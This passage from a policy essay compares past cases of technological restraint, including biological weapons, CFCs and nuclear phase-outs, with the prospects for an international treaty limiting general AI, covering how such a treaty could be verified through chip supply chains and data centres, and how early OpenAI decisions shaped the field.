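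Restraint has lasted longer with human reproductive cloning. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, but nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person.

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The United States gave up little by signing, because it had nuclear weapons and because germs are slow, hard to aim and dangerous to the army that uses them.

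The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Most countries did not pursue biological weapons, but the treaty did not stop a powerful state that was willing to lie.

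Hunt cites a stronger agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s, which 98% of countries have ratified. It has its own inspectors, who confirmed in 2023 that the last declared stockpiles had been destroyed. However, Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

Refrigerators and spray cans once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Rich countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones change their factories. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and every UN member eventually joined it.

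Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report what they produce and trade, and scientists can check the reports by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years when they should have been falling. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Substitutes made the agreement affordable, and the companies that had made CFCs could sell the substitutes instead. Some of these are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 countries agreed to reduce those too.

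Italy closed its last nuclear reactors in 1990, after a referendum, and Germany closed its last three in April 2023. Each country decided this for itself, without a treaty requiring it. Anyone could see whether a large power station was running. The two countries replaced nuclear power with coal, gas, imported electricity and, later, wind and solar power.

The energy sources that replaced nuclear power could be worse. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out cost between 3 and 8 billion euros a year, mostly because more people died from coal plant pollution. Restraint by some countries did little to stop others. France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, China is building more reactors than any other country, and Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025.

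### Whether general AI meets the same conditions

| Technology | Substitute | How others detect violations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo editing | Embryo testing | Colleagues, journals and journalists | Mostly held; one known violator |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | No inspectors | Most countries complied; the Soviet Union cheated |
| CFCs | Other chemicals | Trade records and air measurements | Held, after one serious violation |
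| Nuclear power | Other sources of electricity | Power stations are visible | Held in a few countries; some reversed it |
| General AI | Tools, if they are good enough | Data centres are visible, but not what they compute | No international limit yet |

These cases show that people sometimes give up a useful technology, but they don't show that countries would give up general AI. None of the four technologies offered its first user a lasting advantage over every rival, whereas many leaders believe that general AI would.

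The concentration of chip production and the size of data centres would help inspectors. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so inspectors can find them with satellite images and information from power companies. A gigawatt data centre would be much harder to hide than a biological weapons factory, which the Soviet Union could disguise as a civilian laboratory.

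But finding a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a superintelligence, forecasting the weather or answering customers' questions. A treaty would need something like the records Aguirre wants to build into the chips. It would also need China's cooperation as China makes more of its own chips. TechRadar reports that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips the United States still lets them buy, while developing their own supply. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If they catch up, inspectors will no longer be able to rely on a few foreign suppliers.

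Falling costs would make any limit on computing harder to enforce each year. Software is much easier to copy than a chemical plant. A thief can carry away a trained model on a few hard drives, and a competitor can imitate one without stealing it by training another model on its outputs. A treaty could stop a new model from being built but would be far less effective at recovering one that had already spread.

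The biggest difference between limiting general AI and phasing out CFCs may be the effect on profits. Chemical companies replaced CFCs with another product that they sold to the same customers. AI companies could sell specialised tools instead of general agents, but investors have paid for data centres in the hope of a much larger market. The better these tools become, the less people will lose by giving up general AI, just as they lost little by giving up CFCs. If only general AI can do what customers want, governments will have to enforce a limit on it against the wishes of both companies and voters.

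### Decisions that shaped today's AI

Path dependence means that early choices make some later choices easier and others harder. Fletcher and Khan looked for such choices in the history of generative AI, partly to challenge the idea that the present situation was inevitable. They emphasise three decisions by OpenAI:

- In 2019 it created a profit-making subsidiary and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, which gave it the money for larger models and a need for products to sell.
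- In 2020 it offered GPT-3 as a paid online service instead of releasing the model. This turned the model into an asset to protect, and other groups responded by building open versions.
- In 2022 it launched ChatGPT, which made fluent conversation the public's idea of intelligence and drew far more attention from customers and regulators.

Fletcher and Khan suggest that commercial priorities drew attention away from smaller, specialised and hybrid systems, and that rising costs, legal limits on data and energy shortages might bring developers back to them. They call this a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because nobody can observe how the field would have developed if OpenAI had acted differently. Google invented the transformer and was building its own large language models, so another company might have taken the same path a little later. Others also built open versions of GPT-3, which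 shows that OpenAI could not prevent the spread of similar models by restricting its own.

Government choices could have more lasting effects because they apply to many companies at once. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that small changes in incentives or regulation may have large, path-dependent effects on how AI develops. In the payoff example, for instance, with a 20% risk of disaster, a country should build if it is 50% confident in its rival's restraint but hold back if it is 60% confident. A modest inspection agreement could raise confidence by that much, and it would be easier to reach while most advanced chips still come from a few factories.
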